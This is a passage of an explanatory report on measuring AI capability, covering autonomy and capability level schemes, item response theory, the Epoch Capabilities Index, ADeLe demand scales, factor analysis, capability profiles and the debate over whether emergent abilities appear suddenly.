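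It also matters who sets the threshold. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that a definition of AGI is less independent, though not necessarily false, when its author profits from a particular verdict. Such a definition is like a safety standard written by the company it regulates. The same concern applies when a developer writes the danger levels against which it tests its own models.

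### Capability and permission

A system's level of autonomy can mean what it is able to do alone or what its owner lets it do alone. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), of the oil company ExxonMobil, use a separate scale for each in *Separating Capability from Permission*, with levels C1 to C5 for capability and A1 to A5 for permitted autonomy.

| Level | Capability (C) | Permitted autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
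| 1 | recognises patterns or gives a result when called | does a single task when a person calls it |
| 2 | reasons well enough to advise | advises, and people act |
| 3 | plans and uses tools to complete a set task | acts under supervision, with approval or a way to undo or limit mistakes |
| 4 | works out and completes open-ended work from a goal | acts without approval for each step, within fixed limits |
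| 5 | runs a whole operation, monitoring it and adapting | makes decisions within policies set beforehand |

Reviewers first assess capability, which caps the autonomy they can permit, so a C4 system can have at most A4 autonomy. They then consider the risk and choose a lower level if necessary. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 because it can plan the whole job, but it runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Another system, rated C3, helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It may only give advice (A2) because a wrong decision about equipment is hard to reverse once the equipment is down a well.

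The separation is useful because the owner can change a system's permission without implying that its ability has changed. If the company built a reliable way to undo repairs, it could give the first system more freedom the next day. On a single scale of autonomy, that change would look like technical progress.

The cap is less convincing. A spam filter recognises patterns, so it would be at C1 and could act only when a person called it. But spam filters sort messages all day with nobody watching, which is usually fine because the job is narrow and people can recover a lost message. Zheng and colleagues themselves say a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly limited scope. The safe amount of freedom depends at least as much on the job as on how well the system reasons.

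### One model on four schemes

GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that did well on the ARC-AGI-3 games, can serve as a test case for the schemes. The four placements below are this report's inferences from the wording of the schemes.

| Scheme | Inferred level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI*, general column | at least Emerging (1 of 5) | results in games can't establish the 50th percentile on most tasks |
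| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale | at least G.3 (3 of 5) | the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a published rating of G.3 |
| Communications of the ACM's hierarchy | 4 or 5 (of 7) | it is a language model, and such models now also learn from reward |
| OpenAI's stages | at least agent (3 of 5) | it can write programs, run them and act on the results |

The numbers measure different things, so they don't have to match. Astra could be at level 1 for average performance across most jobs and at level 3 for the kind of product it is. Three of the four rows give only a minimum because the higher levels require evidence about a very wide range of tasks, and even an excellent result on one benchmark adds little of that evidence.

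Astra's level in the narrow column could depend on the harness. With the Provider Adapter, Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median human, so it would probably be at least Competent at these games. Its much lower scores on the Standard harness might justify a different level, and Morris and colleagues' percentiles don't determine which setup to grade.

Aguilera Briones found a similar disagreement about AGI itself. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks, and checked it against several families of definition using sources from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on a psychological profile or on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not, nor did the family that includes *Levels of AGI*. An economic definition needed evidence about AI replacing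 workers. He made these judgments alone, and he says others still need to apply his method independently.

### Agreement and prediction

Little is known about whether assessors would usually agree on a system's level. Zheng and colleagues want different reviewers to reach the same conclusion about similar systems, but they leave studying how reviewers' judgements vary to future work. A simple first study could have two teams separately grade the same 50 systems, then correct their rate of agreement for chance.

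Some disagreements between assessors are predictable, and both sides can be reasonable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo an efficacy of 1 because it has a limited effect in a simulated setting. Another assessor could argue that AlphaGo controls nearly everything a player can control in a game of Go. That would fit the scale's highest degree of impact, "approaching full environmental control", which corresponds to an efficacy of 3 in a simulated setting.

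Assessors also have to agree on whether they are grading a whole system or its parts. The parts of ExxonMobil's data system are each at C3, but Zheng and colleagues put the whole at C4 because the parts together can find a gap, diagnose its cause and repair it. Someone who graded only the parts would report a lower level, even if they graded each one correctly.

The OECD's scales are the easiest of these schemes to test for predictive power, because the OECD plans to compare AI's levels with the abilities that jobs demand. If AI is at level 3 in language and a task needs only level 2, a suitable system should be able to handle that task's language. Researchers could check such predictions on new tasks and compare them with predictions from ordinary benchmark scores. Ratings that average strengths and weaknesses will probably predict poorly, for example when a language model reads problems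 at level 3 but solves them at level 1.

Chojecki makes the much bolder prediction that a level-3 system will reach level 4 and then level 5, which he calls superintelligence, in a finite time. He proves this under certain conditions, one of which is that every score below its target keeps rising by at least a fixed amount for each unit of resources the system uses. Any score that does this must eventually reach its target. The proof therefore depends on the assumption that progress never slows below that rate, and placing a system at level 3 gives no reason to believe that assumption.

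## Can one continuous scale measure AI capability?

One can place each system on a continuous scale instead of sorting systems into levels. The obvious scale is the percentage of correct answers on a benchmark, but percentages from different benchmarks aren't comparable. A model that scores 60 per cent on school arithmetic may be much weaker than one that scores 30 per cent on research mathematics. Psychologists faced the same problem with exams in which different people answer different questions, and developed *item response theory* to deal with it.

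### Item response theory

In this theory, each test-taker has a latent ability, which nobody can observe directly but which one can infer from a pattern of successes and failures. Each task has a difficulty on the same scale. In the simplest version, the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ succeeds on a task with difficulty $b$ is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta - b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

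The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It equals 0.5 when ability matches difficulty, so a task's difficulty is the ability at which a model succeeds half the time. This is the Rasch scale that child psychologists fitted to the theory-of-mind tasks.

Suppose model A has ability 0, model B has ability 1, and both try three tasks:

| Task | Difficulty | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds | Difference |
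|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 88% | 95% | 7 points |
| Medium | 0 | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| Hard | 2 | 12% | 27% | 15 points |

B is one unit better than A throughout. On every task, B's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are about 2.7 times A's, but the difference in their success rates depends on the task.

We can also use the theory to compare models that took different tests, provided that something links the tests. Suppose A has tried only the easy and medium tasks, and B only the medium and hard ones. A's results show that the medium task is two units harder than the easy one, and B's show that the hard task is two units harder than the medium one. On the medium task, which both tried, B is one unit ahead. We can therefore predict that A would succeed on the hard task 12 per cent of the time, although A has never tried it. If A had tried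 only the easy task and B only the hard one, nothing would link the tests, so any difference in ability would fit the results.

Fuller versions of item response theory add parameters. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes *discrimination*, which sets how quickly the chance of success rises with ability. Stanford AIMS Lab, which applies the theory to AI models, also includes a parameter for guessing, since a model that guesses at random gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

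When they use a single ability, all these versions make the strong assumption that if B has a better chance than A on one task, B also has a better chance on every other task where ability helps. A single ability therefore can't explain a reliable reversal, such as A being better at coding and B being better at reading charts.

### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to whole benchmarks. The team came from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They treated each benchmark as one large task and predicted a model's score with

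$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The fit used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A standard fitting program adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values.

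The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves every prediction the same, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of one older benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. The result is an interval scale, so ratios between capabilities have no meaning. GPT-5's capability of 2.65 is 1.66 times GPT-4's 1.60, but a different choice of zero would change that ratio.

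The *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses the same method with more convenient numbers. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to get a general rating. The fitting program estimates all models and benchmarks together, so a model's rating can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds other models or benchmarks, even if the model's own scores have not changed.

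### What a difference of ten points means

According to Epoch AI, a rise in ECI score from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Under the formula, both rises multiply a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor, though they don't add the same number of percentage points. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists the scores of models about ten ECI points apart on a practice version of a mathematics contest for American high-school students and on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark.

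| Model | Index | Practice contest | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 120.1 | 3% | not listed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 7% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning at length | 140.6 | 69% | 7% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 150.0 | 87% | 25% |

The middle step added 62 percentage points on the contest and the last step only 18, while FrontierMath scores rose more in the last step. Steady progress would produce some of this pattern because benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve. Scores barely change as models improve while still far too weak for the benchmark, then rise rapidly, then level off.

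But the curve can't explain all of it. If the formula fitted perfectly, each step of ten points would multiply the odds of success on the contest by about the same amount. The actual factors are roughly 2, 30 and 3. The factor of 30 comes from the step where the newer model could reason at length before answering, which helps a great deal with contest mathematics. Allowing Claude Opus 4.1 to do this raised its contest score from 40 to 69 per cent but its index only from 138.6 to 140.6. So an important change in how a model produces its answers can have very little effect on its position on the general scale.

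The same ten-point gain can also correspond to different gains in usefulness. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long people take) that a model completes half the time. At that rate, a ten-point gain would take a model from 15-minute tasks to one-hour tasks, or from two-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks.

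Even the equal spacing is partly a convention. If we replace each ability $\theta$ with $e^\theta$, three models with abilities 0, 1 and 2 now have abilities of about 1, 2.7 and 7.4. If we transform the difficulties in the same way, the chance of success becomes ability divided by the sum of ability and difficulty. The second gap is now almost three times the first, but every prediction stays the same, so no test result could show which spacing is right. Calling two gaps on the index equal means that they correspond to equal differences in the logarithm of the odds of success.

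### Where the index fits badly

A single number still predicts benchmark scores fairly well. The formula accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 per cent on those with more than 25.

The errors follow a pattern, though. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Differences in a single ability can't produce this kind of reversal. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analyzed nearly the same data and needed a second dimension, which he called "Claudiness" and described as being good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

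The difficulty of a new benchmark is also hard to estimate when nearly every model scores close to zero, because a very hard benchmark and an extremely hard one then produce much the same data. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, describes a related trade-off in test design. If 1,000 questions all have similar difficulty, they separate models near that level very well but others poorly. Spreading out the difficulties covers more models but measures each less precisely.

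The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even though the questions would be the same. Epoch AI warns that developers can train models to do well on popular benchmarks, and that makers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, may do so more aggressively. The capability gap between open-weight and closed models may therefore be larger than the index indicates.

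### Measuring what each question demands

The index infers difficulty from how other models did, while ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels") starts from what the questions require. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced ADeLe in the preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* published a revised version under the same title in April 2026 (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

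ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven are for general capabilities such as logical reasoning, verbal expression and modelling other minds, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person to answer. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and has no upper limit, although the current descriptions stop at "5 or above". In one puzzle, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the task is to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle may be at level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

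The separate scale for length distinguishes how long a task is from how advanced the required skills are. A question with ten simple additions is harder to get entirely right than one with a single addition, but it doesn't need more advanced arithmetic. Most benchmarks would simply count the longer question as harder, as with the 20-step task described earlier.

The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, using written descriptions and three example questions for each level. Five people also rated a sample. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with each other averaged 0.83, and GPT-4o's agreement with the ratings they settled on after discussion averaged 0.86.

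These are good results for a graded scheme, but they don't fully establish agreement beyond chance. The usual form of this index assumes that people rating at random would choose each level equally often, so it can look too high on a scale such as modelling minds, where most questions are at level 0.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues group the questions by their level on that scale. At each level they keep only the questions whose levels on the other scales are no higher, so that the demand they are studying is the most likely cause of failure. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve predicts 50 per cent success.

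Llama-3.1-405B has an ability score of 4.3 in natural science knowledge and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40, but it wouldn't change the success rate at each difficulty level or the ability score. Unlike a rating on the Epoch index, the ability score also doesn't depend on how other models did.

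The measurement depends on the rubrics and the fitting method. Zhou and colleagues call their scales ratio scales, and "no demand" is a plausible zero. But it's harder to show that level 4 demands twice as much as level 2 when the levels come from verbal descriptions. The fit also includes an assumed point of zero success at level 20, which carries half of the total weight. Because the data have few questions above level 5, ability estimates above 5 rest partly on that assumption.

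### Does ADeLe predict new results?

Profiles can explain results that look contradictory. Zhou and colleagues compare four benchmarks that are all supposed to test reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5 per cent on GSM8K (school arithmetic), 61.8 on the easy part of OlymMATH (contest mathematics), 59.1 on GPQA (science questions) and 13.3 on the hard part of OlymMATH. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy contest problems, but the model did slightly worse on it because GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge, which a single difficulty score for each benchmark would not show.

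In the preprint, the researchers also tried to predict whether each of 15 models would answer a question correctly. They trained a separate predictor for each model, using the question's 18 demand levels and a figure for how hard the answer was to guess. A predictor's score is the probability that it gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table compares this method with two predictors that used the question's text instead.

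| Test | Demand levels | Specially trained language model | Numerical codes for the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |

On entirely new benchmarks, the demand-based predictor fell to 0.75 and the other two fell much further. Predicting from a model's average score alone would get 0.5 on this measure, because it gives every question the same chance of a correct answer. The demand-based predictor was also well calibrated, so when it gave questions a 70 per cent chance of a correct answer, the model got about 70 per cent of them right.

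This is better evidence of predictive power than any of the level schemes offers. But it supports the demand scales more directly than the ability profiles, because each predictor learned from thousands of a model's own answers and didn't use the 18 abilities in that model's profile. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the scales predicted about as well as all of them. The strongest model they tested, OpenAI's o1, already answered 84 per cent of the questions correctly, so current models would need a harder set.

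### One factor or several?

*Factor analysis* is a way to look for a small number of unobserved factors that could produce the correlations between benchmarks, without assuming that one scale is enough. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on all the others, a single factor will account for most of the variation.

Early studies disagreed about how many factors explain language models' test scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found three in data on 29 models: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found that a single factor fitted its 12 tests poorly. Two factors fitted better. A general factor behind all the tests accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance, and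 a weaker one covered knowledge, reading and writing.

Newer studies also find a strong first factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variance. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explained almost 70 per cent. However, a standard comparison with random data supported up to three factors, and the researchers used three in their main predictions.

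It's tempting to conclude that models have something like general intelligence, but shared growth could produce the same pattern. Larger and newer models usually have more training data and better training methods, which help with many unrelated things at once. Suppose we test two models of each size on coding and translation:

| Size | Model | Coding | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 22 | 18 |
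| Small | 2 | 18 | 22 |
| Medium | 3 | 52 | 48 |
| Medium | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| Large | 5 | 82 | 78 |
| Large | 6 | 78 | 82 |

Across all six models, the correlation between coding and translation is 0.99, and one factor accounts for over 99 per cent of the variance. But at every size, the model that is better at coding is worse at translation, so the factor mostly measures size.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 between the comprehension factor in the 29-model study and the logarithm of model size, so size could account for about half of the factor's variance. In Ilić and Gignac's study, size explained only 25 per cent of the variance in the general factor. Size therefore doesn't explain all of the variance, but data and training methods can also improve from year to year at any given size.

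Release dates also complicate the analysis. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that scores on different benchmarks have risen together over time, and that the table of scores has systematic gaps. Researchers rarely run older benchmarks on newer models, and newer benchmarks didn't exist when older models came out.

Even a strong general factor among models of the same size and date wouldn't show that a single mechanism produces it. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point about human intelligence in 1916. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws equally on 70 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 49 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 0.7. A general factor would then appear even though no general ability exists. To find out whether a model uses one mechanism for several tasks, researchers would have to look inside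 it, as they did with the network that planned its moves in Sokoban.

### The case for profiles

A capability profile keeps the scores for different abilities separate. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's version, which covers eight basic faculties (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning) and two that combine them, problem solving and social cognition.

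For each faculty, evaluators would give the same range of private tasks, under the same conditions, to a system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The system's score would be the percentage of these people it outperforms. The researchers expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to be unable to do some things that most people can.

So far they have drawn profiles only for imaginary systems, because they lack good tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to build such tests.

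One of these profiles is above the human median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet this standard. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share must be higher, but it is probably still well under half. A system could therefore fall short of this profile and still be as capable as a typical person.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) scores models on a similar scheme. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten domains from a leading theory of human cognitive abilities, and each contributes up to 10 per cent to the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

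The total score roughly doubled, but unevenly. Three domains accounted for 19 of the 30 extra points, and three others didn't improve. GPT-5 got full marks in two domains and zero in long-term memory storage. These results are from 2025 and may not describe current models.

The total can also make a system seem closer to the goal than it is. A model with full marks in nine domains and none in the tenth would score 90 per cent, even if it could never remember anything new. As Aguilera Briones points out, the definition requires a system to match people across the whole profile, so a score of 90 per cent doesn't mean it has met nine-tenths of the requirement in any useful sense. Chojecki's geometric mean would go to the other extreme and give this model 0.

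### Jaggedness

Researchers call a profile *jagged* when a system is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. Zhou and colleagues give the example of language models that solve difficult college mathematics but stumble over some basic arithmetic. They also found that different changes improve different parts of the profile. Larger models had more knowledge, while models that reason at length were better at logic, quantitative problems and, more surprisingly, questions about other minds. (That last result rests on only about 300 questions.)

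How jagged a set of abilities looks depends on the measure used. If we ranked tasks by their difficulty for language models, people would look jagged, since most can fold laundry but can't recite the capitals of 190 countries. The DeepMind team accepts that some human faculties may not matter for AI and that AI may have abilities people lack. A human-based profile is most useful for predicting how a system would do in work designed for people.

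Models with almost the same index can have very different strengths. On Epoch AI's list, six models with indexes between 136.2 and 136.5 scored from 22 to 51 per cent on the practice mathematics contest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning scored lowest, and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored highest.

Equal averages can also hide differences that matter for a particular job. Suppose two models have these success rates:

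| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Reading charts | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 90% | 35% | 60% | 70% |
| Q | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

An employer can't use an average to choose between P and Q, because the better choice depends on the job. P is clearly better for a job that involves only coding. If a job requires reading a chart and then writing a program based on it, and mistakes in the two steps are independent, P succeeds 33 per cent of the time and Q 49 per cent. On work that needs all four abilities, P succeeds 18 per cent of the time and Q 24 per cent.

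A general factor explains 70 or 75 per cent of the variance among models that range widely in ability, but someone choosing a model usually compares a few of the best, which are close together. In late 2025, the top ten models in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly five points on the index. Among models that similar, the differences in profile that the general factor doesn't capture matter much more, as with the two large models in the coding and translation example.

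Profiles also have a drawback: dividing the same number of questions among 18 abilities leaves fewer for each, so the separate scores are less certain. As a compromise, Epoch AI offers separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. If a model has a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160, its mathematics results are what one would expect from a model with a general index of 160.

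### When to use a single number

A single number works best for tracking the whole field over many years. Most benchmarks are useful for only one to three years before models score close to the maximum, and a common scale connects old tests with new ones. The scale can also help someone estimate how a model would do on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on, or draw up a shortlist of models.

A continuous scale is less reliable for detecting sudden acceleration in AI progress. Ho and colleagues tested this with synthetic data. When progress doubled in speed for all models and the data were moderately noisy, their method detected the change within two or three months. But when there was no acceleration, it still detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to look for other evidence.

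For a particular job, the separate scores are more useful, and a test on the actual work is better still. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its general index despite being very good in its own field. This also matters for safety, because a model with a modest general rating could still be unusually good at hacking. Epoch's cybersecurity index uses many tests that aren't part of the general one. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold also needs tests of that specific danger.

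A single number, like the performance levels described earlier, is a poor guide to how a system selects its behaviour. Questions such as planning problems with disguised names can help distinguish remembering solutions from working out new ones, but they may make up only a small part of the data. ADeLe's scale for unusual questions partly separates memory from reasoning, but it too records only whether the answers are right. Finding out whether a model can do means-ends reasoning requires testing for it directly.

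## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow or train?

Larger language models predict text better than smaller ones, and the improvement is regular enough to forecast. Researchers measure prediction error by the *loss*, which for a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. As training compute grows, the average loss falls along a smooth curve.

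Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, pointed out that scores on some tasks don't follow this pattern. They stay near zero, or at the level of guessing, through several increases in size and then rise well above it. Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. These are some of their examples, with the scale at which each ability appeared:

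| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Doing better on mathematical word problems by writing out steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
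| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The largest GPT-3 model failed the test in the last example, and its developers wrongly suspected that the model's design was to blame. PaLM later passed with much the same design and far more compute. But the next smaller PaLM model had only 62 billion parameters and used about a tenth of the compute. There was no PaLM model between the two, so the results can't show whether the ability appeared suddenly or improved rapidly but gradually.

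Wei and colleagues didn't claim that an ability requires a model of a particular size, since better data or training can bring it out in a smaller one. They also warned that strict scoring might make steady improvement look like emergence, which soon became the main point of dispute.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. As in the 20-step task described earlier, an answer often counts only if every part is right. If an answer has ten symbols, and each is right with probability $p$ independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability $p^{10}$.

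| Chance that each symbol is right | Symbols right on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The first improvement adds three correct symbols but raises the all-or-nothing score by only 11 percentage points. The last adds less than one symbol and raises the score by 55 points. The all-or-nothing score therefore shows most of the progress at the end, even though most of the gain in correct symbols comes at the start.

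A short test exaggerates the effect. On 200 questions, the weakest of these four models has an 82 per cent chance of getting every question wrong, so it will usually seem to lack the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked both points with GPT-3 models, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted how many symbols were wrong in the same answers, the apparent jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but added more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They acknowledge that errors in real answers aren't independent, but the simple formula still matched the general shape of the results.

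Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under just two kinds of scoring, exact match and multiple choice. That figure is weaker evidence if many of the tests used those two scores anyway. Better evidence comes from the LaMDA models, whose jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues scored the probabilities the models gave to each option. They also made image classifiers that improved smoothly seem to gain an ability suddenly, by giving credit only when a classifier labelled several images correctly.

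Their argument seems weaker for multiple-choice tests than for long answers. On a question with two options, a model's score goes from 0 to 1 when its probability for the right option rises from 49 to 51 per cent. But if the questions on a test differ in difficulty, the model will cross the halfway point on them at different sizes, and its average score should rise fairly smoothly. For the average to jump, the model has to start getting many questions right at about the same size, which the scoring rule alone doesn't explain.

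Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says, more cautiously, that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages and that nothing in it shows that language models can't have emergent ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

### What a smoother score measures

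A smooth score may not measure the ability people care about. A bank account number with nine of its ten digits right is useless, so an all-or-nothing score is the right one for someone who needs account numbers copied. In the example above, usefulness rises from almost nothing to 90 per cent, even if the model's method never changes. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric arguably depends on what people want.

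A smooth score can also improve when a model has learned nothing about the answers. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used for LaMDA, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option, so lower is better. Suppose a model guesses at random on a four-option test and gives each guess a probability of 100 per cent. It scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, or 1.5 on average. If it learns to give every option 25 per cent, its score improves to 0.75, although it is no better at picking the right option.

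Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found real models doing something like this. They trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. On eight of these, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, two of them exams and two mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. (A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11 per cent for the right next token.)

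Du and colleagues still found the threshold when they scored the two exams on continuous measures. The probability the models gave the correct option began to rise only at about the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but until about that loss it was no better than 0.75, which a model can get by giving every option equal probability.

This result supports the idea that emergent abilities are hard to predict, but not that they appear suddenly. Scores were flat among models with a loss above 2.2, so extrapolating from those models couldn't have predicted the later progress. Below that loss, however, scores rose gradually.

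Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters did equally well on the tasks when their losses were equal, so a smaller model could catch up with a larger one by training on more text. The figure of 2.2 would probably change with a different training text or a different way of splitting it into tokens.

It's also unclear what the models learned at the threshold. Earlier research suggests that much of the jump on MMLU comes from learning to answer in the multiple-choice format. A model might be able to name the treaty that ended a war and still fail because it doesn't reply with the letter of the right option. Learning the format can't fully explain Du and colleagues' results, because the word problems weren't multiple-choice.

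Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists didn't think the argument about metrics fully dispelled the idea of emergence. The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks the dispute over metrics misses what emergence is. In his view, an ability such as recognising cats belongs to a whole network and can't be derived from what the individual neurons do. He may be right, but this doesn't settle whether abilities appear suddenly, since a property of a whole system can also develop slowly, as a traffic jam can.

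### Same size, different outcome

Most studies of scale train one model at each size, because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers at each size and changed only the *random seed*, the number that determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data.

In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, most models either succeeded or failed almost completely. The share that succeeded grew gradually with model size.

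An invented example shows how this produces a jump. Suppose a successful model scores 90 per cent and an unsuccessful one scores 0.

| Size | Share of models that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 4 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

A laboratory that trains one model at each size will most likely see scores of 0, 0, 90 and 90 per cent, and report an emergent ability at size 3. By chance, it might instead see success at size 2 and failure at size 3. A laboratory that averages hundreds of models at each size will see steady progress, but no individual model scores the average of 54 per cent.

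Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst symbol in each answer, which is a continuous quantity, and the models still fell into two groups. The split was therefore not just a product of strict scoring, which is evidence against the idea that a better metric will smooth out every jump.

There was also a real threshold, but at a smaller size than a single series of models would suggest. Models with one layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were. Successful models suddenly began to appear at three layers, though most models of that size still failed. So some models may learn a task at a much smaller size than a typical model needs.

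Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They made 80 copies, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of each with random values, and trained the copies further on news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the text, some copies scored close to zero because they couldn't use the answer format, while others reached at least the 25 per cent expected from guessing. All the copies of a model three times as large scored about 25 per cent or higher.

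These are toy models or partly rebuilt ones. Training a frontier model 80 times would cost far too much, so nobody knows how much luck was involved when a large model was the first to show some ability. For small models, at least, a statement such as "models of this size can add long numbers" may be true of only some training runs.

### Induction heads

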